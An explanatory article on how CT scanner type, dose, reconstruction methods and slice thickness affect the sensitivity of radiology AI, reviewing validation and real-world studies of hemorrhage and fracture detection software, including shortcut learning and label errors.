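# How scanner type and image quality affect the sensitivity of radiology AI on CT

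## How a CT image is made and why a detection algorithm depends on it

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Radiologists use it to look for bleeding inside the skull, tumors, blood clots, fractures and many other conditions. Hospitals can now buy software that analyzes the same images and flags those that appear to show a particular disease. Developers train and tune this software on past scans, called its development data. Hospitals then run it on scans of other patients, taken on other machines with other settings.

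Sensitivity is the share of scans with the disease that the software flags, and specificity is the share of scans without the disease that it leaves unflagged. When sensitivity falls, the software misses more disease. This can happen because a hospital's patients differ from those in the development data, or because its images do. A CT image is the result of a calculation, so two scanners can produce visibly different images of the same body.

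### Tube, detectors and dose

Inside the scanner, an X-ray tube and a bank of detectors opposite it rotate around the patient while the table slides through the ring. The detectors sit in rows along the length of the body, and each row records a thin band, so a scanner with more rows covers more of the body per turn. A current Canon scanner has 320 rows of 0.5 mm each, enough to cover 16 cm at once. Older scanners cover less and may turn more slowly, which gives the patient more time to move and blur the image.

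The tube current sets how many X-rays leave the tube each second, and the dose rises in proportion to it. When Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, raised the current on a GE scanner from 10 to 300 milliamperes, the dose went from 0.68 to 20.46 milligray, a thirtyfold rise in both. (The dose figure is the CTDIvol, a standard index of a scanner's radiation output.)

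The same current can give different doses on different scanners. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (Amirian, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes scans of one phantom, an artificial torso printed in iodine ink on paper, on 13 scanners from four manufacturers at eight Swiss centers. Reaching 10 milligray took 75 milliampere-seconds (current multiplied by time) on one Toshiba scanner and 155 on another. Hospitals also choose different doses for the same examination. *Assessment of image quality and impact of deep learning-based software* (Bos, Demircioğlu and colleagues, 2024) reports median doses of 30, 33 and 48 milligray for routine head CT at three sites.

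### Reconstruction and the kernel

Each detector reading gives how much X-ray the body absorbed in total along one line. Reconstruction is the calculation that turns these readings into a grid of small volumes, or voxels, each with a value in Hounsfield units (HU). Water is 0 on this scale and air is −1000. Many important findings are faint. Fresh blood in the brain, for example, is only a few tens of HU above the surrounding tissue.

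The oldest method in routine use is filtered back-projection. The computer first sharpens the readings with a filter, called the reconstruction kernel, because the image would otherwise be blurred. It then spreads each reading back along its line and adds up the results from all angles. A sharp kernel brings out fine detail but also amplifies noise, the random speckle in the image, while a smooth kernel suppresses both. Filtered back-projection treats its readings as free of noise, according to *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction*, so image quality suffers when the dose drops.

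In iterative reconstruction, the computer starts from an estimate of the image, calculates the detector readings that estimate would produce, compares them with the real readings and adjusts the estimate, repeating these steps until the error is small. *Deep learning–based reconstruction may improve non-contrast cerebral CT imaging* dates the first hybrid versions fast enough for wide clinical use to 2009, and the first US clearance of a full model-based version to 2011. These methods remove a good deal of noise, but at high strength they can make the image look blotchy or plastic.

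Deep-learning reconstruction followed around 2019. It uses a neural network trained on high-quality scans to produce low-noise images. A detection algorithm that reads these images is therefore analyzing the output of another network, which the detection algorithm's developers may never have encountered.

### What differs between scanners

Hospitals choose the dose and the slice thickness within the limits of the machine. For example, Amirian and colleagues wanted 2 mm slices on all 13 scanners but had to use 2.5 mm on the three made by GE.

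Each manufacturer has its own kernels and reconstruction methods, and their names are little help in finding equivalents. Jordan and Misseldine (2025), in *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening*, wanted to make lung scans look alike across the US Veterans Affairs hospitals. They could not tell from the documentation which kernel to use on most of the scanners, so they measured sharpness and noise on a phantom for six models from three manufacturers. The best matches for GE's "Chest" kernel were "B36" and "B41" on Siemens scanners and "C" on the Philips one. A Siemens kernel commonly used for lung imaging failed their test for measuring small nodules, partly because it exaggerated edges.

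The reconstruction methods available on a scanner depend on its age. According to *Transferability of radiomics models between deep learning and conventional CT reconstruction algorithms*, some older scanners lack iterative reconstruction, and GE offers its deep-learning method only on newer ones. The newest detectors count individual X-ray photons, whereas conventional detectors measure their combined energy. In *Visualization of bone details in a novel photon-counting dual-source CT scanner*, the thinnest available slice was 0.2 mm on the photon-counting scanner and 0.6 mm on the conventional one. Kernels with the same name do not always match across the two types of scanner. *A methodology for incorporating a photon‐counting CT system into routine clinical use* reports that a conventional kernel's best match on the photon-counting scanner was more often the kernel one step sharper than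 the one with the same name.

Two deep-learning reconstruction methods can also behave quite differently. Meier and colleagues compared Canon's and GE's methods on a phantom, using filtered back-projection on the same scanner as the baseline for each. At a high dose, Canon's method increased sharpness at a bone-like edge by 67 to 84% with the body kernel and reduced it by 18 to 21% with the lung kernel. GE's increased it by 4 to 15% with every kernel. As the dose fell, the Canon images lost sharpness and their noise became coarser, while the GE images changed little, so the term "deep-learning reconstruction at low dose" covers different kinds of images. Some of Canon's advantage at high dose may come from its deep-learning images having a finer pixel grid than its filtered back-projection images. Two of the three investigators have funding from both companies. The study did not test whether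 people or software detected more or less disease on the images.

### Noise, slice thickness and small lesions

The effect of dose on noise follows from counting. If a detector receives N photons on average, chance makes the count vary by about √N, so the relative error is √N/N, or 1/√N. The number of photons is proportional to the dose, and so

noise ∝ 1/√dose.

Image noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. By this rule, the head scans that Bos and colleagues collected would have about 26% more noise at 30 milligray than at 48, if everything else were equal. The rule holds best for images reconstructed with filtered back-projection. Iterative and deep-learning reconstruction methods remove part of the added noise, by amounts that vary with the product.

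A thicker CT slice collects more photons per voxel, which reduces noise, but it also averages all the tissue within it. When a small lesion shares a slice with normal tissue, this averaging lowers its contrast, which is called the partial volume effect. For example, a lesion that is 3 mm thick and differs from its surroundings by 30 HU has an average contrast of 30 × 3/5 = 18 HU in a 5 mm slice that contains all of it. Going from 1 mm to 5 mm slices also divides the noise by √5, or about 2.2. Detection depends on the contrast-to-noise ratio. The table assumes noise of 20 HU in the 1 mm slices, and therefore 8.9 HU in the 5 mm slices.

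| Lesion thickness | Contrast, 1 mm slice | Contrast, 5 mm slice | Contrast-to-noise, 1 mm slice | Contrast-to-noise, 5 mm slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 30 HU | 6 HU | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 mm | 30 HU | 18 HU | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 mm | 30 HU | 30 HU | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The 3 mm lesion becomes easier to pick out in the thick slice, despite its lower contrast, but the 1 mm lesion loses more than half of its contrast-to-noise ratio. A lesion √5 mm (about 2.2 mm) thick is equally easy to pick out in either slice. Thick slices therefore make the smallest lesions harder to detect. If a hospital switches to them, its software could keep finding large bleeds but miss more tiny ones.

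This calculation assumes that the noise in one slice is independent of the noise in the next. Overlapping slices break this assumption because they share readings. Some iterative methods break it too. *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture* explains that these methods reduce noise largely by making neighboring voxels more alike. When noise is correlated, thick slices gain less than a factor of 2.2, and the break-even point shifts toward larger lesions. The calculation also treats each slice on its own. An algorithm that combines neighboring slices could average the three thin slices that contain the 3 mm lesion and reach a ratio of 2.6, which is better than the thick slice's.

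In *Task‐based evaluation of axial and multiplanar reconstructions in computed tomography*, Monnin, Viry and colleagues (2026) tested Canon, GE and Siemens scanners and found that the kernel affected sharpness within a slice, while head-to-foot resolution depended mainly on slice thickness. This matters for software that analyzes side or front views, which the scanner builds by re-slicing the original stack. With a sharp kernel, side views on the GE scanner had 60% of the resolution of the original slices when the slices were under 1 mm thick, and 30% when they were 2 to 3 mm thick. On the Siemens scanner, the figure stayed at 83% across these thicknesses.

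### From image to score

A detection network performs a long series of calculations on the values in the image. In the common convolutional type, the first layers slide small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image to pick out local patterns such as edges and spots. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer produces a single number, the score, often scaled to look like a probability. Training adjusts the weights until diseased images in the development data score high and the others score low. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with nearly seven million weights, trained on chest X-rays. Nothing in the training procedure limits the weights to anatomy, so they can also respond to the grain of the noise or the halo that a sharp kernel leaves around an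 edge.

The operating threshold is the score above which the software reports a finding. Suppose that scans with a lesion have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that the threshold is 0.5. Sensitivity is the part of this distribution above the threshold:

sensitivity = Φ((mean − threshold) / standard deviation) = Φ(1.5) = 93%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a blurrier image lower the mean score to 1.5. The threshold is then only one standard deviation below the mean, and sensitivity falls to Φ(1) = 84%. The software has not changed, yet it misses 16 lesions in every 100 where it used to miss 7.

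Whether the hospital can recover the lost sensitivity without more false alarms depends on how blur affects the scores of healthy scans. Suppose these scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives a specificity of 69% at the same threshold of 0.5. If blur leaves them unchanged, lowering the threshold to 0 brings sensitivity back to 93% but reduces specificity to 50%, because the image has lost information that helped separate diseased from healthy scans. If blur instead lowers the scores of all scans by 0.5, the same adjustment returns sensitivity to 93% and specificity to 69%.

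That second case is easy to overlook because many studies report only the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, it stays at 0.92 in this example when all scores fall by the same amount, while sensitivity at the fixed threshold drops by nine percentage points. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that clinically important measures can change after a scanner replacement or software update even if a model's AUC remains stable.

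### Scanner signatures as shortcuts

A change in the image can also mislead a network without hiding the lesion. If one scanner produced most of the images of sick patients in the development data, any traces it leaves in its images help to predict disease. Training pushes the network to use these traces, but this shortcut fails wherever the scanner is no longer associated with disease.

The best-known demonstration concerns chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues used 158,323 of them from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the odds of pneumonia were more than 40 times higher at Mount Sinai. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount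 Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no data for developing the model. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart, since a rule that ranked images only by hospital scored 0.861.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It could use the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the film, but it did not need them. On average, almost three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

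To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the number of patients and the overall rate of disease stayed the same.

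Scanners can cause the same problem within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), and a network could tell the two departments apart without error. The investigators noticed the difference in equipment only when they later looked through the images by hand.

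The Mount Sinai study is limited evidence about scanners because it used X-rays, its hospitals labeled pneumonia by different methods, and the Indiana set contained only 39 cases. Zech and colleagues also reset the threshold for each test to keep sensitivity near 95%, so any loss of performance appeared as false alarms. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had a specificity of 43% there and 17.5% at the NIH. At a hospital that installs a product with a fixed threshold, sensitivity may fall instead.

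Later work supports the idea that shortcuts harm performance. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to avoid using the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the chest. That direction can indicate how ill a patient is, because bedside X-rays of the sickest patients are usually taken from front to back. The network performed better at outside hospitals than one with standard training.

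Phantom CT scans from Switzerland show that images differ measurably between scanners even when the object scanned is the same. Amirian and colleagues extracted numerical features from one small region, a cyst in the artificial liver, and found that the images grouped by manufacturer. They then trained networks to distinguish four types of liver tissue and tested them on scanners absent from the training data. Accuracy fell only slightly. Differences between tissues were larger than differences between scanners, and the investigators had first converted all images to the same voxel size, which removed some of the variation. The result shows that detectable scanner differences do not always lead to errors. It is only partly reassuring, however, because the investigators acknowledge that the task was easy, and a faint bleed is much harder to distinguish than a liver cyst.

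### A new hospital and a changing hospital

A domain shift is a difference between the scans an algorithm was developed on and the scans it is used on. At a new hospital, the shift is present from the first day and usually has several causes, including different scanners, protocols and case mix (how many patients are ill and how large, old or subtle their lesions are). External validation, which tests the algorithm on scans from hospitals that supplied no development data, measures the combined effect of these differences. It cannot by itself show how much of a loss in performance the scanner caused.

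Drift is a change in an algorithm's performance over time at a hospital that already uses it, measured against that hospital's earlier results. A new scanner, a software update, a lower dose or a change in which patients the hospital receives can cause it. If sensitivity drops in the month after an update while the patients stay much the same, the update is a likely cause. An algorithm can also perform poorly at a hospital from the start without drifting.

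In published data, drift is not always easy to separate from differences in how the test sets were put together. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on the one that ran until January 2022. Some of that gap may come from how the sets were assembled rather than from drift, because their collection periods overlapped by more than ten months.

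## Tests on other hospitals' scans and in daily use

An algorithm usually performs worse on scans from hospitals that supplied none of its development data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the external images. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), a drop the reviewers called modest. For 21 of those (24% of the total), it fell by at least 0.10, which they called substantial.

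The review measured performance by AUC, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a news report on the review, so its figures do not directly give the number of missed cases. The algorithm in the earlier example had an AUC of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 93%. If its AUC fell by 0.05 only because diseased scans scored lower, its sensitivity would fall to 86% at the same threshold, and a drop of 0.10 would reduce it to 79%. If the AUC fell only because healthy scans scored higher, sensitivity would stay at 93% and false alarms would increase.

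Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because the external test sets were often small. But chance alone would produce gains about as often as losses, and only four algorithms gained 0.05 or more. Yu and colleagues also mention possible publication bias. If developers tend not to publish poor external results, typical losses are larger than the review suggests.

No characteristic of the studies predicted how much an algorithm's performance would drop on external images. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes the reviewers as finding that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of contributing institutions had a significant effect. The reviewers were also wary of the few algorithms that did better on external images. The largest gain came on a public set of breast ultrasound images that were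 very easy to classify.

The review is only a rough guide to CT because it mixes CT with X-rays, ultrasound and other kinds of imaging, and nearly half of the algorithms dealt with the chest. Another broad review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reports an average loss of 6% in 77 comparisons between internal and external results. The changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Most of the externally validated studies in that review date from 2018 and 2019.

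More recent reviews cover intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), the CT finding on which researchers have tested commercial detection software most. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 studies. Average sensitivity was 90.7% for products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 95.5% for other algorithms, so the cleared products missed about twice the share of bleeds. Specificity was almost the same in both groups.

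The gap may reflect harder tests and does not mean that the cleared products are worse. Researchers tested all of them on private hospital data, whereas they tested many of the other algorithms on public data, nearly always from a single competition that also supplies many developers with training scans. The review also left out chronic bleeds and follow-up scans, so sensitivity across all the scans a hospital does could be lower than either average.

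It is often hard to know what to compare a commercial product's field results with. Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection*, identified 19 hemorrhage products and asked the companies for their internal validation studies, but none disclosed any. Published sensitivities ranged from 68.2% to 99.7%, in studies with very different patients and designs.

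### Early tests on unselected scans

An algorithm can lose performance without leaving its developers' hospital. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston built a network to detect intracranial hemorrhage and then ran it on 2,606 consecutive head scans from their own emergency department, taken between September and November 2017. AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning algorithms need real-world testing* (2018) gives the results:

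| | Original test set | Consecutive emergency scans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 87.1% |
| Specificity | 95% | 58.3% |
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.834 |

The network raised 1,018 false alarms. Image artifacts such as motion and streaks contributed to 463 of them, and dense but normal folds of the brain's lining contributed to 420. The network also missed 21 scans that the radiology reports had counted as positive. A neuroradiologist reviewed these and found that 11 contained small bleeds that were not visible on the axial (horizontal) slices, two contained bleeds of 3 and 10 mm between the brain and the skull, and eight contained no acute bleeding.

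The two test sets also had different proportions of scans from two scanner manufacturers. The researchers added 674 of the false-alarm scans to the development data, with a better balance between the manufacturers, and specificity improved significantly. But the added scans also gave the network more examples of harmless findings that look like blood, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the original loss was due to the scanners.

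A commercial product did much worse on neck fractures. Voter and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran Aidoc's software on 1,904 CT scans, and it found 67 of 122 fractures, a sensitivity of 54.9%, with a specificity of 94.1% (Ridley, 2021, *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*). The software was more likely to miss old fractures and fractures of the vertebral body or of osteophytes, the bony outgrowths that form on aging spines.

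The investigators found no significant effect of scanner model, but a study of this size could only have detected a large one. If two scanner models had each produced half of the 122 fracture scans, the AI's sensitivity would have had to differ by about 18 percentage points between them for the difference to be statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, which would matter to patients.

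The same group had earlier tested a commercial hemorrhage product and also found lower accuracy than in published studies. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, the software did worse on patients who had had brain surgery, and its performance varied with the type and number of bleeds. The investigators also measured numerical features of the images that might have revealed a difference in quality or texture, but these did not differ significantly between the scans the software got right and those it got wrong. The investigators could not identify the cause of the lower accuracy.

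### Hemorrhage software in large health systems

The largest of the recent field studies tested an FDA-cleared product on 101,944 head CT scans of 74,142 patients at 17 hospitals in one academic health system. Chavoshi and colleagues at Emory University published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2025, and Willemink (2026) summarizes the results in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*. Specificity was 97.6%, but sensitivity was markedly lower for bleeds that were small, old or confined to one compartment of the skull. Among outpatients, sensitivity was only 72.2%.

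A conference abstract by the same group, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues' *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, covers a smaller set of 48,208 scans from one year. The product found 81.5% of the 3,136 bleeds, compared with a sensitivity of 93.6% in its FDA clearance. The margin of error on the 81.5% is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Specificity was 97.4%, higher than the 92.3% in the clearance.

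| Type of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |
| In several compartments | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

A higher operating threshold would produce lower sensitivity and higher specificity. A threshold that suits the clearance data may be too high for a hospital whose scans generally score lower. But patients with subtler bleeds would also lower sensitivity, and patients with fewer harmless findings that look like blood would raise specificity. The published rates alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

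The abstract breaks down the results by the characteristics of the bleeds and the patients, but not by scanner. Seventeen hospitals may seem like a broad test of equipment, but they all belong to one health system, and Willemink points out that the range of manufacturers and reconstruction settings may be limited as a result. (He was writing for Segmed, a company that supplies imaging data and so has an interest in the case for more varied data.)

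Radiologists can still catch a bleed that the software misses. Many of these products are triage software, which moves suspected positive scans up the radiologist's reading list, and the radiologist still reads the rest. Willemink also describes a 2024 study of 9,954 scans at the University of Alabama with a product from the same vendor. Radiologists' accuracy in detecting hemorrhage was 99.5% without the software and 99.2% with it. When triage software misses a bleed, the main risks are that the scan waits longer in the queue or that the lack of an alert reassures the radiologist too easily.

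Teleradiology services read scans from many hospitals, so they can test software on a wider range of equipment. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), by Del Gaizo and colleagues, covers 61,704 consecutive head scans from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' program and compares radiologists' reading times before and after the software was introduced. According to the study's data card, Del Gaizo's *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, the software was version 1.0 of Avicenna.ai's CINA and the investigators had no industry support. A test this large gives a good average for the program, but the average can be high even if the software does badly at one hospital. If 5% of the bleeds come from a hospital where sensitivity is 60%, and sensitivity is 90% everywhere else, the overall figure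 is 88.5%.

### Four products on the same scans

Products are difficult to compare across studies because each study has different patients. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* by running four products on the same 436 emergency scans from a hospital in Seoul. Three neuroradiologists determined that 52 of the patients had acute bleeding.

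Sensitivity ranged from 85% to 92% (44 to 48 of the 52 bleeds), and none of the differences between products was statistically significant. HyperInsight–ICH and AVIEW NeuroCAD had higher specificity (100% and 99%, rounded) than the other two products.

The size of the bleed affected detection much more than the choice of product did. All four products found every large bleed but missed 17% to 35% of the small ones. Judging from these percentages, there were 23 small bleeds, of which the best product missed four and the worst missed eight. The investigators put the boundary between small and large at 10 mm³ and the average bleed at 33 mm³, but they almost certainly meant milliliters, because a cube of 33 mm³ is only about 3 mm across.

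The study provides little evidence about differences between scanners, since all the scans came from two Siemens models with the same 4 mm slice thickness. It also excluded 179 of the initial 615 scans, including follow-up scans and scans with severe motion or metal artifacts. The results therefore apply to first scans of reasonable quality, and the products' sensitivity across all the hospital's head scans could be lower.

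### Smaller hospitals

Most of these studies come from large academic centers, where doctors see more severe cases and often have newer equipment. Smaller hospitals may have fewer specialists at night to catch what the software misses.

In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested RAPID ICH at hospitals in Esbjerg and Grindsted, Denmark. They used 844 consecutive emergency scans from 2021, all taken on one Siemens scanner. The software found 55 of 63 bleeds, a sensitivity of 87.3%, and had a specificity of 74%. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 90.8%.

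The FDA clearance for that version of the software gives a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%. With only 63 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for the Danish sensitivity runs from 76.5% to 94.4%, so the study is compatible with either no loss of sensitivity or a serious one. Seven of the eight missed bleeds were small, at most about 6 mm. The loss of specificity is much clearer. The software raised 203 false alarms, most often from thickening of the brain's lining or harmless calcifications, which become more common with age, and the median patient was 67. The company has since released a version with better reported results, which the investigators could not test on the same scans.

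When fewer patients have a bleed, a larger share of the software's alarms are false. In Denmark, only 21.3% of its alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 78% would have been correct if 52% of the scans had contained a bleed, as in two of the earlier studies of RAPID ICH. A hospital that looks only at the share of correct alarms could blame its scanner or software when neither had changed.

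A Finnish study is the main counterexample to the pattern of losses. Thanellas, Peura and colleagues (2023), in *Development and External Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network to detect subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain). They tested it on 519 consecutive emergency scans from five smaller hospitals without neurosurgery departments. None of these hospitals' scanners had contributed training data, and they were newer than the scanners that had. The network found all eight hemorrhages, with a specificity of 87%.

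Eight cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. An algorithm with a true sensitivity of 80% would find all eight about one time in six, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 100%. The five hospitals also belong to the same group that supplied the training scans, Helsinki University Hospital, so their patients may resemble those in the development data more closely than patients at a foreign hospital would. In principle, this helps in studying the effect of scanners because the population stays roughly constant while the equipment changes, but such a study would need far more than eight hemorrhages.

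The same study has stronger evidence from scans taken in Switzerland and India on seven scanners. The network found 136 of 137 hemorrhages on these scans, which suggests a sensitivity of at least 96% on similar scans, even allowing for chance. So sensitivity does not necessarily fall much at a new hospital.

However, the developers had favored sensitivity over specificity, and the network raised a false alarm on 37% of the scans without a hemorrhage. With a lower threshold, scores can fall further before the software misses a bleed. The test may also have been easier than daily practice. The investigators kept only the Indian scans on which three raters had agreed, which tends to remove faint and doubtful bleeds. They acknowledge that the foreign scans may have suited their algorithm and that the results could be too high.

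### Labels taken from radiology reports

To measure sensitivity, researchers need to know which scans show disease. Having experts reread 100,000 scans would take years, so the largest studies label each scan from the report a radiologist wrote at the time. Errors in these labels can make an algorithm look worse or better than it is.

The Boston study shows the first of these effects. Eight of the 21 apparent misses had no acute bleeding and were mislabeled because the original reports used hedged wording. Removing those eight scans raises sensitivity from 87.1% to 91.6% (142 of 155). This correction is partial because the researchers did not recheck the 142 scans that both the report and the network had marked positive, or look for bleeds that both had missed.

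Because bleeds are rare, even a low rate of false "hemorrhage" labels can greatly lower the measured sensitivity. Chavoshi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract labels from the reports, and about 6.5% of the 48,208 scans were labeled "hemorrhage." If GPT-4o had wrongly given this label to 1% of the scans without a bleed, that would be about 455 scans, or one in seven of those labeled "hemorrhage." The detection software would correctly leave nearly all of them unflagged, but each of these would count as a miss. The true sensitivity would then be about 95% instead of the reported 81.5%.

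An error rate of this size is plausible. The group tested GPT-4o on 100 reports labeled by attending radiologists and found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97% for extracting hemorrhage and its subtypes, or false labels in about 3% of negative cases. The rate for hemorrhage across all the scans was probably lower, because 3% would mean about 1,350 false labels, and the detection software had only about 580 apparent misses. But 100 reports are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and a rate of 0.1% would barely change the result. Wrong labels could also exaggerate the difference between large and small bleeds, since a report is more likely to be ambiguous about a faint spot than a large hemorrhage.

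Other features of the labels raise the measured sensitivity. If a radiologist and the software both miss a small bleed, the scan is labelled negative and the software's miss isn't counted. Radiologists who can see the software's alarms may also look harder at the scans it flags, and so record a larger share of the bleeds it finds than of those it misses. Chavoshi and colleagues excluded cases the radiologist had described as uncertain, which probably removed some of the hardest bleeds to detect.

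Expert rereading can also miss bleeds. In the Danish study, two senior neuroradiologists labeled the scans from the same 5 mm slices that the software analyzed. The partial volume effect makes the smallest bleeds faint in thick slices, so both the experts and the software could have missed some. The measured sensitivity would then be too high, and a study of how slice thickness affects missed disease would fail to count the cases it was meant to find.

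### Separating the scanner from the patients

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that a prediction model's performance should be expected to vary between places because patient populations and measurement procedures vary. In radiology, the scanner is part of the measurement procedure.

Case mix alone can produce losses as large as those in the field studies. Take an algorithm that finds 97% of large bleeds and 75% of small ones, and suppose that every hospital uses identical scanners and settings. At a hospital where 80% of bleeds are large, its sensitivity is

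0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 75% = 92.6%.

Where only half are large, it is

0.50 × 97% + 0.50 × 75% = 86%.

Sensitivity differs by 6.6 percentage points, although the algorithm is equally good at finding a bleed of a given size at both hospitals.

The Emory figures are close to those in this example. The product found 95.9% of large bleeds and 75.2% of small ones, so its overall sensitivity of 81.5% means that about 70% of the bleeds were small. With the same two rates, it would reach the 93.6% in the FDA clearance if only 11% of the bleeds were small. A clearance test with that mix could therefore explain the whole gap without any effect of the scanner. The clearance test may not have had that mix, however, and differences in the age of the bleeds or in the labels could also have contributed.

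A change of scanner could lower overall sensitivity by the same amount. Suppose the first hospital keeps its mix of 80% large bleeds but replaces its scanner, and the new images reduce sensitivity for small bleeds from 75% to 42%. Overall sensitivity is then 0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 42% = 86%, the same as at the second hospital. The two hospitals need different remedies, but readers can't distinguish between them if a study reports only overall sensitivity. They can if it reports sensitivity separately for small and large bleeds, at least in this simple case.

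| Situation | Large bleeds found | Small bleeds found | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% large, original scanner | 97% | 75% | 92.6% |
| 50% large, original scanner | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| 80% large, new scanner | 97% | 42% | 86% |

In real data, bleeds in the same size category can still differ between hospitals. One hospital's "small" bleeds may mostly measure 8 mm and another's 3 mm, and they may also differ in age and location. Comparing the hospitals on "small" bleeds alone would then still mix the effects of patient and scanner differences.

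Adjusting for the share of patients who have the disease, which studies nearly always report, would not remove the effect of disease severity. This share does not enter into the calculation of sensitivity or specificity, but it often changes along with severity. A hospital that receives patients already diagnosed elsewhere, for example, may have both more bleeds and larger ones. Antulov and colleagues suggest that a lower share of positive scans could explain why their sensitivity and specificity were below those of earlier studies. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) makes the general point that markers often perform differently across populations, especially when the outcome is more common in one than in the other.

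A better scanner can lower an algorithm's measured sensitivity even when the algorithm detects more disease. Suppose radiologists find 100 bleeds on scans from an old scanner, and the software finds 86 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. A new scanner with thinner slices reveals ten more tiny bleeds in the same patients. The software finds the original 86 and three of the new ones, so its sensitivity falls to 81% (89 of 110).

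Differences between patients can also distort comparisons of scanners within one hospital, because hospitals don't assign patients to scanners at random. Emergency patients often go to one machine and outpatients to another. At Emory, the software found only 72.2% of the outpatients' bleeds, so a scanner used mainly for outpatients could appear to cause missed bleeds even if its images were as good as those from other scanners.

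The time of day can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that hemorrhage software in an emergency department performed somewhat worse during night shifts. The software works the same way at night, so the patients, the images or the reference diagnoses must have differed. If a hospital runs only one of its scanners after midnight, any drop in performance during those hours will appear in that scanner's results, even if the scanner did not cause it.

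## Comparisons between manufacturers and scanner models

Validation studies often split an algorithm's results by scanner manufacturer. They usually report no significant difference in sensitivity, but their groups tend to be too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

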